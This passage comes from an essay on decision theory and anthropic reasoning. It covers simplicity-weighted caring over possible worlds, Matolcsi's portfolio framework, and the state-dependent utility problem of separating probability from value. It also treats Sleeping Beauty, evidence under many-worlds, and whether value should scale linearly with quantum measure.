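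Garrabrant replied that each world has only one weight. His weights are subjective because he believes that there are no objective ones. If he learned that there were, he would replace his own weights with them rather than multiply the two together. This is consistent, but it makes his care for simple worlds look less like an ordinary value, because a parent, for example, doesn't think of her love for her child as a substitute for a measurement that nobody has been able to make.

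He accepted the comparison with the teapot and thought there was no objective difference between the two cases. He also thought that no objective principle makes killing wrong, but killing still seemed bad to him, and in the same way simple worlds still seemed more important. Kokotajlod counted this against the theory. If physicists disagreed about how an experiment would turn out because they used different simplicity priors, those who predicted wrongly could say that they just happened to live in a more complicated world than the ones they cared about, so no result could show that they had been wrong.

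This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory's predictions to count as support for it. It matters less if the theory is meant to guide choice among worlds that all exist anyway. The believer in the teapot would still behave very strangely if she cared enough about it to send a spacecraft, and her friends could argue with her as they might with someone who had any other strange value.

### How quickly should concern fall?

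Benya accepted most of Garrabrant's view but doubted that anyone cares about simplicity as much as it requires. Benya asks us to imagine hearing a bell, and then a voice announcing to everyone on Earth that all mathematical structures exist, none more than any other. If the announcement is true, there are worlds much like ours where people are about to hear it, and where the announcement is the one glaring exception to otherwise simple laws.

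If describing the exception takes only 100 extra bits, the simplicity prior gives a world with the announcement about $10^{-30}$ times the weight of the same world without it. Benya would care somewhat less about the world with the announcement, but not nearly that much less. Many people would agree, because it is hard to believe that hearing a strange voice could make somebody's suffering almost irrelevant.

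This matters because Benya was confident, but not certain, that there is no objective measure. If some experiences do exist more than others, that could be extremely important. Benya therefore considered acting as if existence matters until something as disorderly as the announcement happens, and only then acting on the theory that it doesn't. With simplicity weights, this plan looks silly, because nearly everything at stake under that theory is in worlds where nothing disorderly ever happens. But if disorderly worlds matter almost as much as orderly ones, the plan gives up much less.

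Whether the plan is worthwhile can depend on the weights. Suppose Benya is 90 per cent confident that no objective measure exists. If that is right, acting on it everywhere would gain 1 unit of value. With simplicity weights, the plan loses nearly the whole unit, an expected loss of about 0.9. If Benya's weights instead give disorderly worlds 40 per cent of the total, the plan loses only 0.6 units, an expected loss of 0.54. Now suppose that if an objective measure does exist, the plan gains $G$ units over ignoring it. The expected gain is $0.1G$, so the plan is worthwhile if $G$ is above about 9 with simplicity weights, or above 5.4 with Benya's.

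So the plan could be sensible even with simplicity weights, provided existence would matter enough. It is harder to compare how much is at stake under two theories that disagree about what matters, because there is no obvious common scale. Benya's more modest practical advice still holds despite this problem. It is to treat the measureless multiverse as the best current hypothesis but keep looking for alternatives. One alternative is that the idea of "all possible computer programs" is somehow incoherent, so that some experiences we can imagine are mathematically impossible.

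In the discussion, Garrabrant traced Benya's intuition to diminishing returns. If simple worlds matter more because more strings produce them, they are like many copies of the same thing, and we tend to think each extra copy adds less. He suspected that we wrongly apply this idea to separate universes because it works within our own. Benya replied that this missed the point, because the announcement is a single obvious exception to simple laws, and a human sense of how orderly a world is may differ greatly from its description length.

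Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought the discussion didn't need worlds. He argued that a person making a decision has only a mental map of events, and if she has the same map in two worlds, she will do the same thing in both. Her map favours simple patterns because evolution eliminated minds that expected things to happen because they had never happened before. This plausibly explains where the preference comes from, but it assumes that evolution happened in an orderly world, and Nesov acknowledged that he used his own preference for simplicity in choosing that explanation.

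Dai questioned whether simplicity should have a special role. A brain contains a finite amount of information, so any way of caring that fits in a brain has a finite description. A universal prior gives some weight to every such description that a computer can use, so it can't be too far from what a person cares about. That could explain why the prior seems reasonable to us even if it doesn't match our values. But if a person's way of caring takes a thousand bits to describe, the prior might still give a world only $2^{-1000}$ of the weight that she would give it. Dai concluded that the simplicity prior might be a distraction, and that people first need to understand what it means to have values.

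### A portfolio of ways to care

David Matolcsi agrees that simplicity shouldn't have a special role. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he proposes a framework for what an agent might do without it, called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. He doesn't believe in objective morality, and he expects his values to change if he ever has time to examine them properly. Until then, he treats the weights, like his moral views, as rough guesses about what he would eventually endorse.

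The agent in this framework doesn't have to choose a single weighting of worlds. She has many *distributions*, each of which is a different way of spreading her concern over worlds and over the moments within them, and she decides how much each distribution matters to her. A distribution gets a score $s_i$, which can't be higher than 1 however well things go, and a weight $w_i$. Her overall utility is

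$$U=\sum_i w_i s_i,$$

so no distribution can contribute more than its weight.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, a distribution with a weight of 2 per cent covers all of space and time, with concern falling by 1 per cent for every billion years after the big bang. If the whole universe were full of joy, the distribution would get a full score and supply 2 per cent of the highest possible utility. Its weight would stay at 2 per cent even if we discovered a hundred times as many stars. Because a distribution can't supply more utility than its weight allows, a claim that infinite rewards are at stake can't make one with a tiny weight dominate the decision.

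Suppose people could fill 0.3 per cent of space with joy, instead of 0.2 per cent, for a billion years beginning 13 billion years after the big bang. That period has about 0.9 per cent of the distribution's total concern. The score would rise by 0.001 × 0.009, or about nine millionths, and overall utility would rise by 2 per cent of that. The agent adds up such effects across all her distributions, including the effects of other people's choices that are correlated with hers, and picks the action with the highest total.

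Matolcsi gives only about 0.1 per cent of his care to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. He is a mathematician and likes simplicity, but he doesn't see why it should matter so much more than everything else. One could instead rank possible worlds by how dramatic they are, giving half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He also cares about making the best possible worlds even better and the worst ones a little less bad. He calls all such distributions "mystical".

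Matolcsi also thinks that starting with a pure simplicity prior is cheating. People find it appealing because they have already seen how well simple laws explain experiments. If God spoke from a burning bush and said that the world was full of spirits and miracles, it would be odd to reply that you had already decided to care only about worlds with simple laws. Matolcsi would rather start with a wide range of concerns and use his observations to work out which of them he can do something about.

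### From 0.1 per cent to 99 per cent

Matolcsi argues that someone who gives 99.9 per cent of her care to worlds unlike ours would still behave almost normally, because her decisions depend on her *influence*, the weighted difference that her choice and the choices correlated with it make to what she values. If she cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them, a good plan is to get a sword if she has seen a lot of dragons and not to get one if she hasn't seen any. She still cares about the dragon worlds, but her actions in a world without dragons usually make no difference to them.

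Matolcsi makes a rough estimate of the influence of a person who sees an orderly world. Simple worlds receive 0.1 per cent of her care, and her choices affect them directly. The other 99.9 per cent goes to mystical worlds, which she could affect only if, for some strange reason, an orderly-looking world were a good place from which to influence them. For example, a god in the most dramatic possible world might raise its heirs in worlds with simple physics and later bring them into its own. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of 0.1 per cent and divides by four because they are so contrived. That leaves 0.999 × 0.001 × 1/4, or about 0.025 per cent. Added to the 0.1 per cent for simple worlds, this makes up about 20 per cent of her total influence.

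He then makes two further reductions. The first is for the time he lives in. He believes that people alive now can affect the long-term future far more than a medieval peasant could, so his influence on simple worlds is unusually large. But it is much less clear that a god choosing heirs would prefer him to the peasant. The second is for ignorance, since he has some idea how to improve a world that is roughly as it seems but almost none about how to please an unknown god.

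| Stage | Simple and naturalistic worlds | Mystical worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Care before any observation | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Influence after seeing an orderly world | 80% | 20% |
| After allowing for the present time | 90% | 10% |
| After allowing for ignorance | 99% | 1% |

The first row measures care and the others measure influence, so the walker in this story never comes to care more about simple worlds, but finds that they are nearly the only ones she can do much about. Matolcsi thinks the remaining 1 per cent is a reason for him to become wiser and kinder, which would be useful in almost any world, and perhaps to call his grandparents a little more often.

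Matolcsi says that these numbers are all more or less made up. The initial 0.1 per cent matters little, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. If he had started with 1 per cent for both the simple worlds and the strange stories, the mystical share after the first step would still be about 20 per cent. The result does depend on the two figures being equal. When a reader asked why they should be, Matolcsi answered that both depend on how odd it is to attach special value to simple physics, and that if he finds it odd, he should expect a god to find it odd too.

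That is a reasonable guess, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. Suppose he still gives simple worlds 0.1 per cent of his care but gives the strange stories 10 per cent. His influence on mystical worlds is then 0.999 × 0.1 × 1/4, or about 2.5 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for simple ones. The mystical share would be 96 per cent after the first step and still about half after the same reductions for time and ignorance, so a person with these weights might reasonably spend much of her life trying to guess what gods want.

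### Whether the weights can justify anything

The framework easily handles some of UDASSA's problems. If a civilisation builds the largest obelisk in the universe, the moments around it become simpler to describe, but Matolcsi declines to care about them more for that reason. He expects his final values to include a rule against "shenanigans", and he sees no need to make it mathematically elegant. Such a rule would be an evasion for someone who thinks of weights as facts, but it is much easier to defend as part of a person's values.

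The same freedom makes it hard for the framework to give definite answers to other questions. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible, and both predict a million worlds with different physical constants. On theory A, life can exist in all of them, and on theory B in only one, though B doesn't predict which. Counting inhabited worlds gives odds of about a million to one in favour of A. Matolcsi thinks this favours A too strongly, because then even very good evidence that life needs special conditions couldn't persuade us that it does.

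In one version of his answer, he gives ten parts of his care to living beings across both theories together, one part to living beings if A is true, and one part to living beings if B is true. Almost all the inhabited worlds belong to A, so the first ten parts depend almost entirely on what happens if A is true. That makes eleven parts for A and one for B, so he would bet as though B had a probability of 1/12, or about 8 per cent. He finds this roughly right. But if he kept the ten shared parts and gave four to each theory separately, the probability would be 4/18, or about 22 per cent. The framework allows this too, because his only constraint is that when he divides a distribution in two, the parts together should have less weight than the whole, and four plus four is less than ten.

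Matolcsi worries that he could keep inventing distributions until he got the answer he wanted, and he would like to see whether other people using the framework reach similar conclusions. In the discussion of *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a commenter hoped that general moral preferences would limit this freedom, so that nobody could justify an arbitrary decision just by saying that they care more about some world. Such preferences limit a person very little unless she settles on her weights before she looks at the problem.

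If the wishful thinker cares mainly about worlds where wishes have always come true, then once she sees that her world is orderly, she has lost most of her influence over what she values, and she will behave much like everyone else. But if she cares mainly about worlds where her lottery ticket wins tomorrow, nothing she has seen counts against them, because those worlds have also been orderly so far, and buying the ticket determines whether she wins there. To avoid this result, Matolcsi has to say that such a distribution is too specific and peculiar to deserve much weight. He does give less weight to more specific and weird distributions, but he also says that he decides what counts as weird, and the wishful thinker can say the same.

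## Can an agent's odds be told apart from what it cares about?

Two customers spend all their savings on lottery tickets. One cares about every world in the ordinary way and is convinced that she will win. The other is the wishful thinker, who knows that most of her counterparts will lose and cares mainly about the few who win. The shopkeeper can't tell from their purchases which is which, and watching all their other choices might not help.

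### Moving a factor from one side to the other

Take a rainy world A and a dry world B, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. If $u_A(a)$ and $u_B(a)$ are the utilities of an act $a$ in each, its expected utility is

$$U(a)=p_A\,u_A(a)+p_B\,u_B(a).$$

Now multiply $p_A$ by any positive number $c$ and divide $u_A(a)$ by $c$ for every act. Their product stays the same, so the total does too. The new probabilities add up to $S=cp_A+p_B$, and to make them add up to 1 again we divide both by $S$. The result is

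$$U'(a)=\frac{cp_A}{S}\cdot\frac{u_A(a)}{c}+\frac{p_B}{S}\,u_B(a)=\frac{U(a)}{S}.$$

Since $S$ is the same for every act, the best act is still the best.

For example, one walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.8 and cares equally about the rainy and dry worlds. A second walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 but cares four times as much about the rainy world ($c=1/4$).

| | First walker | Second walker |
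|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Umbrella in the rain | 5 | 20 |
| No umbrella in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| Umbrella in the dry | 5 | 5 |
| No umbrella in the dry | 10 | 10 |
| Total with umbrella | 5 | 12.5 |
| Total without umbrella | 2 | 5 |

Both take the umbrella. The second walker's totals are 2.5 times the first's, as they would be for any other act, so the two would also agree about every bet and insurance policy. With more worlds, each world can have its own $c$. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) set this out for any finite number of states in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. They note that we can also add a constant to all the utilities in one state, since the agent gets the constant whatever she does.

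### A prize that is worth the same everywhere

Savage, who inferred people's probabilities from their bets, removed this freedom by assuming that a prize is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. If she would rather win a hundred dollars if it rains than if it stays dry, then she must think rain is more likely. Two of his axioms express part of this idea by requiring that her ranking of the prizes be the same in every state and that the event she prefers to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

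Umbrellas violate the first of these axioms, as Karni and Schmeidler point out, because a person strolling in a park may want one only if it rains. Money can violate it too. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an election expert who believes that a certain candidate will win and thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore won't stake anything on his winning, and someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that he had no chance.

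The best-known case comes from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli works through several ways her death might change what money is worth to him. Suppose he thinks each result has a probability of 1/2. In one version, he values money at its face value if she lives but at its square root if she dies, because he would be more cautious without her.

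Suppose he can choose between a bet that pays if his wife dies and a bet that pays if she lives and he also wins a raffle with a one-in-five chance. The second event has a probability of 1/10. If the prize is 100 dollars, the raffle bet is worth 100 × 1/10 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 10 × 1/2 = 5, so he prefers the raffle bet. If the prize is 9 dollars, the raffle bet is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death is worth 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death. An observer can at least see that something is wrong, because this switch breaks Savage's axiom that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event someone prefers to bet on. Baccelli stresses that the switch isn't irrational, since nobody is obliged to be equally cautious whether his wife lives or dies.

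In another version, Mr Smith believes she has a 1/2 chance of surviving, but money is worth half as much to him if she dies. He will then pay twice as much for a dollar he gets only if she survives as for one he gets only if she dies. Savage's method therefore puts her chance of surviving at 2/3, even though Mr Smith breaks none of the axioms. His obeying the axioms shows only that his choices *could* have come from someone who values money equally in both cases. Savage's method gives a unique answer only because it also assumes that Mr Smith values money this way.

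It isn't even clear what "the same prize" means. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point with dollars and yen. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a woman will pay as much today for a dollar delivered in the first event as for a dollar delivered in the second. If we treat a dollar as the constant prize, she gives each event a probability of 1/2. But a yen is worth twice as many dollars in the first event, so she will pay twice as much for a yen delivered then. If we treat a yen as the constant prize, her probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Matolcsi's example, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is a bet that pays ten dollars if there is hyperinflation. The ten dollars may be a poor prize, because they would buy nothing by then.

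Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes should be described more fully, so that Mr Smith wins "50 dollars and my wife has survived" rather than just "50 dollars". This removes the counterexample, but Savage's method then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him 50 dollars and a living wife if the operation kills her. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* favours the approach of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 stopped separating states from prizes and assigned both probability and value to complete ways the world might be. This suits an agent comparing whole worlds. But if the world is part of what she values, no prize is obviously the same in two worlds, so Savage's assumption can't settle how to divide the products into probability and value.

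### Asking about choices nobody can offer

Karni and Schmeidler also found a way to separate the two numbers, and Baccelli explains it. We ask Mr Smith to imagine that a fair coin determines the result of the operation. We then ask whether he would prefer the coin to decide between "she lives and I have 100 dollars" and "she dies and I have nothing", or between "she lives and I have nothing" and "she dies and I have 100 dollars". The coin fixes the probabilities, so his opinion of the surgeon doesn't affect his answer. By varying the sums, we find that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. His real bets were also at two to one, so his values fully explain them, and his probability for her survival must be 1/2.

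This method can't recover every belief. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* proves that the method gives a unique probability when we leave out states in which the person finds all prizes equally desirable. If Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money would matter to him, we can learn that this is why he ignores bets on her death, but not how likely he thinks she is to die.

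The more serious drawback is that nobody can offer him the choice. His wife's survival depends on the operation and not on a coin, so we have to rely on what he tells us he would prefer. Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in this way. One alternative is to study people who can influence which state occurs. The amount Mr Smith would pay for a better surgeon, for example, is evidence of how much he wants his wife to live. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, reports that economists have generally thought the problem could be solved only in such cases, and argues that they are wrong. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, finds that choices often do reveal both numbers when people depart from expected utility, but that doesn't help with an agent who follows the formula.

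Nobody can influence which mathematical worlds exist, so the walker would have to answer imaginary questions. If she thinks only one world is real, we can ask her to suppose that a coin decides which one. If she is certain that both worlds exist, a more natural question is whether she would rather add a happy life to A or to B. Her answer gives the ratio of her concern for the two worlds, and we don't have to divide out any uncertainty about whether they exist. We would still have to separate out any uncertainty she has about which of the two she is in.

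### Sleeping Beauty

A well-known puzzle about uncertainty of this kind shows how values can affect an agent's apparent odds. Researchers put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Some people say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake either way. Others say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

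Matolcsi tries to settle the question with bets. At each waking, Beauty can accept a bet that pays her two dollars if the coin landed heads and costs her one dollar if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she wins two dollars once on heads and loses one dollar twice on tails, so she breaks even on average. Odds of two to one correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

But someone who thinks the answer is 1/2 can accept the same bet. She gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts two losses there, while her opponent gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts one loss. They differ only in whether they put the factor of two in the odds or in the stakes.

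Matolcsi then replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate if a random number, drawn afresh each time, falls below $p$. Her probability for heads is the value of $p$ at which she is indifferent. If two chocolates are twice as good as one, even though she forgets the first, then betting on heads is worth 1/2. The random number is worth $p$ if the coin landed heads and $2p$ if it landed tails, so she is indifferent when

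$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(2p),$$

which gives $p=1/3$.

She might instead think that having the same experience twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. After tails, all that matters is then whether she gets at least one chocolate. The chance that she gets none is $(1-p)^2$, so the condition becomes

$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12p+\tfrac12\left[1-(1-p)^2\right].$$

Multiplying by 2 and expanding the square gives $1=3p-p^2$, or

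$$p^2-3p+1=0.$$

The solution between 0 and 1 is $p=(3-\sqrt5)/2$, or about 0.382. Matolcsi thinks that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, which would put his figure between 0.333 and 0.382. Beauty has the same information about the coin in each case and differs only in how she values repeated experiences, so it is hard to accept that this number measures how likely she thinks heads is.

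He also considers prizes that nobody forgets, such as a new happy planet that appears far away and has no effect on Earth. If two such planets are twice as good as one, Beauty's figure returns to 1/3. But this test fails for other questions. If we bet a planet on whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. If we bet on how many alien civilisations exist, one more planet may add less value to a universe already full of life.

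People who answer 1/3 often appeal to the *self-indication assumption*, under which an observer should favour possibilities in proportion to the number of observers in her situation. There are two wakings if the coin lands tails and one if it lands heads, so tails is twice as likely. The same rule gave odds of a million to one between two theories that differed in how many worlds had life. It also seems to favour any theory with enough people in it. Matolcsi mentions a strand of Mormon theology in which people become gods and create new worlds in an endless chain. Under the rule, this is apparently more likely than every theory with a finite population.

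Matolcsi thinks the assumption is closer to the truth than its rivals, but he does not take sides. He prefers to ask what Beauty is betting and what she values. That is sensible if the only aim is to advise her about bets, but she might also want to know how the coin landed.

### What evidence changes

Perhaps an agent's odds and values can be told apart when she learns something, because evidence should change her beliefs but not her values. Suppose each of the two walkers sees a patch of blue sky, which has a probability of 0.1 in the rainy world and 0.8 in the dry one. By Bayes's rule, the first walker's probability of rain falls from 0.8 to 1/3, and the second's from 0.5 to 1/9. For the first walker, taking the umbrella is now worth 5 and leaving it is worth about 6.7. For the second, taking it is worth about 6.7 and leaving it is worth about 8.9, so both walkers leave the umbrella at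 home.

Karni and Schmeidler show that if two agents make the same choices beforehand and apply Bayes's rule to the same evidence, they make the same choices afterwards, even if their probabilities differ. Evidence multiplies the weight of each world by a factor, and the result is the same whether that weight was purely a probability or partly a measure of how much the agent cares about that world. Learning from evidence therefore doesn't show that an agent's weights are beliefs.

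Scott Garrabrant held that the weights an agent gives to worlds measure how much it cares about them, but he wanted to explain how those weights could still be mistaken. In his example, he has a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, so he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. This doesn't mean he wants heads, only that he would rather receive a dollar in those futures than in the others. Someone who doesn't know the coin is biased gives heads 50 per cent, and she seems to be wrong rather than just to have different tastes.

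Garrabrant's answer relies on the distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. A *terminal belief* is a weighting that a person holds for its own sake, such as a preference for simple worlds. An *instrumental belief* is one she holds because she thinks it follows from her terminal beliefs. Her figure of 50 per cent for the coin is instrumental. She infers it from her preference for simple worlds, where coins keep behaving as they have before, and from the fact that most coins are fair. But she has overlooked that Garrabrant picked this coin to make a point, so her conclusion doesn't follow. Her terminal belief can't be wrong in this way, because she didn't infer it from anything.

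This accounts for most everyday mistakes. Garrabrant could say that even if she had overlooked nothing, a hundred tosses would change her mind, and that this is what it means for her figure to be inaccurate. It doesn't help with the wishful thinker, who gives extra weight to winning worlds as an end in itself. Garrabrant kept ordinary probabilities for questions like the 10,000th digit of pi. That digit is the same in all consistent worlds, so nobody can express doubt about it by caring more about some of those worlds than others. His own view therefore requires at least one kind of belief that is separate from value.

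### Evidence when every result occurs

Many-worlds theory is a harder test. In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) ask how statistical evidence could support the theory if every result occurs. Greaves suggests finding out what branch weights are for by removing them from the theory and seeing what is missing. We would lose a guide to decisions and a way for experiments to count for or against the theory. Greaves's *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* sets out a joint proposal with Myrvold to explain both roles together, using the decision theory of Savage and Bruno de Finetti, which assumes no particular physics.

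An example shows how caring could guide learning. A woman gives equal credence to two theories about a quantum coin. On theory X, the branch where it lands heads has a weight of 0.9, and on theory Y it has a weight of 0.5. She cares about her successors in proportion to branch weight. Before the toss, she plans how the successor who sees heads should bet. A prize that pays that successor only if X is true is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to her, and one that pays only if Y is true is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She therefore wants that successor to bet as if X had a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 64 per cent. This is Bayes's rule with caring weights in place of chances. If the successor sticks to the plan, she treats heads as evidence for X, exactly as a physicist would in a single world.

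The successor might see no reason to stick to the plan. On both theories, somebody was certain to see heads, so she could reason that the result is no evidence about which theory is true, and that the plan only served her earlier self's way of dividing concern. Greaves calls the rule behind this reasoning *Naive Conditionalization*. It assigns a result a probability of 1 on any theory that predicts it in some branch.

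This rule makes many-worlds theory far too easy to confirm. Suppose a physicist gives it a credence of 1 per cent, gives the rest to a single-world theory, and then tosses a fair quantum coin twenty times. The sequence she sees had a probability of about one in a million on the single-world theory, but on many-worlds theory it was certain to occur in some branch. Whatever the sequence, her odds in favour of many worlds rise from 1:99 to more than 10,000:1. Greaves concludes that the rule must be wrong.

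Price (2018), in *Probability in the Everett World*, thinks the rule may be right and that the trouble lies with many-worlds theory. He changes the Sleeping Beauty experiment so that the researchers wake Beauty on one of five days, chosen at random, after heads, and on all five after tails. Suppose she wakes and learns that it is Thursday. She is always woken on Thursday after tails but only a fifth of the time after heads, so it seems that she should favour tails by five to one. In Price's quantum version, a measurement with five equally weighted outcomes replaces the repeated wakings, so that one of the subject's successors wakes on each day. Price argues that a subject who learns it is Thursday can reason as Beauty did and conclude that he has probably branched.

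Beauty's reasoning again uses the self-indication assumption, and whether it carries over depends on how we count successors. If each of the five counts as a full observer, the two cases are alike and Price is right. If we count them by branch weight, each counts as a fifth of an observer, and together they count for no more than the single waking of someone who never branched. Mallah could count them this way, because he takes branch weight to measure the amount of consciousness. Counting by weight is harder to defend if the weights only measure how much the agent cares about each successor, because caring less about a successor doesn't seem to make her existence weaker evidence.

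Price's other objection is that the proposal is circular. He hoped we could learn from evidence which weights to use, but the argument for learning from evidence assumes that we already bet according to definite weights. His character Heretic gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 to two branches that quantum theory weights equally. If she follows the learning plan with her own weights and sees up and down equally often, she will conclude that the branches did *not* have equal weight, while we would conclude that they did. We can't use the results to settle who is right, because we disagree about how to read them. Greaves could repeat that caring by branch weight is a basic principle of rationality, but then our reading of the experiments would depend on that principle, so they couldn't support it.

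The philosophers Dawid and Thébault make a related complaint about Deutsch and Wallace's theorem. They argue that the theorem either adds nothing to what we already learn about the weights from observed frequencies, or conflicts with the way we normally infer chances from frequencies. *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?* describes this dilemma and defends the theorem.

### Surprise and advice

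Surprise also seems to separate odds from values. The first walker gave a dry day a probability of 0.2 and the second gave it 0.5, so the first should be more surprised when it stays dry. But Matolcsi regards surprise as a kind of lost bet, in which a person spends time planning for one thing and another happens. Both walkers had the same reason to plan for rain, so on his account they should be equally surprised. This works fairly well for the election expert, who won't bet money on the candidate but may already be packing her bags. It is less convincing for someone who cares about nothing that would happen after the election, because she could still expect the candidate to win even though she would make no plans for it.

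Advice provides a better test. Mrs Smith has to decide whether to have an operation, and her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure. She wants to know how likely he thinks she is to survive, so that she can combine his estimate with her own values. His betting odds are no use to her, because they also reflect how little he would enjoy the money if she died. For her, the difference between his beliefs and his values is real, even if nobody could discover it by watching him bet.

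Sharing information can also make the two walkers behave differently. Suppose the second walker gives rain a probability of only 0.5 because she read a forecast that the first missed. When she mentions it, the first walker lowers her figure to 0.5. The umbrella and the free hands are now worth 5 each to the first walker, so she no longer minds which she chooses. The second has learned nothing new and still takes her umbrella. They now have the same information, but their choices differ because the second cares four times as much about the rainy world.

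We can still describe this as a disagreement about odds if we say that the second walker's starting probability for rain was unusually high, and that the forecast lowered it only to 0.8. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal. So if we assume that reasonable people start with the same probabilities, any factor that remains after full discussion must come from a difference in values. If we let them start with different probabilities, we can attribute the factor to either odds or values, and the choice is a convention.

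For rain, this convention rarely matters for long. If the walkers collect evidence that favours a dry day by a million to one, the remaining factor of four barely affects what they do. But no evidence can favour one of two worlds over the other if the walker has had exactly the same experiences in both. Suppose she gives one world four times the weight of the other, and a friend weights them equally. If the weights measure caring, the friend's weighting reflects only what the friend cares about, and the walker has no more reason to adopt it than to adopt the friend's taste in chocolate.

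## Should value be proportional to measure?

So far the walker has counted everything in proportion to its weight, whatever the weights stand for, so saving a life counts twice as much in branches with twice the weight. She could agree with someone about every weight and still reject this rule.

### Half for certain, or a 50 per cent chance of everything

A machine is about to end all life, and the walker has to choose its trigger. With one trigger, the machine will certainly destroy life in half of all branches by weight. With the other, it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying life in every branch and a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing.

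The second trigger has to depend on something that is the same in every branch. In the forum post *quantum versus logical bombs*, a computer calculates the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, and the machine spares everyone only if the digit is zero. Nobody knows the digit, so the chance of survival seems to be one in ten, but either everyone lives in every branch or nobody does. For five euros, you can replace the computer with a device that measures a particle, so that the machine spares everyone in branches with a combined weight of one tenth.

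Let $M$ be the share of the multiverse in which life survives, and let $F(M)$ be the value of its surviving there. If value is *linear*, or proportional to measure, then $F(M)=M$, and both of the walker's triggers have an expected value of 0.5. But each extra bit of measure might add less value than the one before. If $F(M)=\sqrt M$, for example, the certain loss of half the branches leaves a value of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, while the gamble is still worth 0.5.

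The post predicts that most people would pay the five euros, because the total destruction of humanity seems much worse than a tenfold cut in its measure, which nobody would notice. This is a plausible guess. People whose values are strictly linear would be indifferent, and would change the triggers back if somebody paid them five euros.

The next question in the post is whether the others would still pay if the device spared only one twentieth of the branches, or one ten-thousandth. If value is the square root of measure, they should stop at one hundredth, because the certainty of saving one hundredth is worth 0.1, the same as a one-in-ten chance of saving everything. Someone who cares only that life survives *somewhere* would pay however small the fraction.

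One commenter thought that something had gone badly wrong if an ethical decision depended on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Another asked whether we should also stop caring about a colony ship once it is too far away to observe. The comparison is fair, because interpretations that predict the same observations can still imply different numbers of people, which is relevant to how bad it is to kill them. The walker also doesn't need to be sure of many worlds. If she gives it a credence of 0.4 and uses the square root, the particle device is worth 0.4 × 0.71 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.58, which is still better than 0.5.

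### Caring about the multiverse as a whole

Deutsch and Wallace's axioms rule out the square root because they allow the walker to care about what happens within each branch but not about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the branches. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, argues that this restriction is unjustified. Decision theory normally allows people to care about anything real. If many-worlds theory is true, the whole collection of branches is real, so a rational person can care about it too. She might want it to contain as many different kinds of life as possible, or want the people in different branches to be equally well off.

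Maximising a weighted sum is itself a way of ranking whole multiverses, and Price thinks a rational person could rank them differently. He adds that Deutsch and Wallace can hardly dismiss attitudes to the multiverse as a whole, since their proof requires an agent to be indifferent between two acts that lead to the same overall physical state.

In his main example, a shark has bitten off his right leg. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it, with a small risk that he will lose both legs or die. It seems reasonable to accept. Then he learns that they will actually copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. He is now much less happy about the operation, and learning that the other ward is in a branch with a very low weight doesn't help.

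Price argues that in a single world, we can largely ignore the patient who might lose both legs because we are confident he will never exist. If every outcome occurs, he will certainly exist and really suffer, so we need a different reason to discount his suffering. Mallah would say there is less of him. Price replies that principles against deliberate harm don't depend on how many victims there are, so it is unclear why they should depend on how much of a victim exists.

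This reply would rule out even ordinary acts. If weight didn't matter, nobody could follow a rule against harming one successor for the modest benefit of the others, just as nobody could follow a rule against killing in any branch. The walker couldn't cross a road to buy milk, because a car would hit her in some branch. Price's discomfort about the operation is still reasonable, but a usable principle of fairness has to give weight some role.

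Greaves answered that fairness applies between different people, whereas all the successors in a quantum gamble are the same agent. Price thinks it doesn't matter whether they are, because decision theory is concerned with what the agent cares about when she chooses, which can include her own future, her children's or a stranger's. Greaves's point does explain why nobody is unjust to herself when she goes to the dentist. But the person who sits through the drilling later enjoys having healthy teeth, whereas the patient with no legs never gets the use of his twin's.

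### Are such preferences unstable or unworkable?

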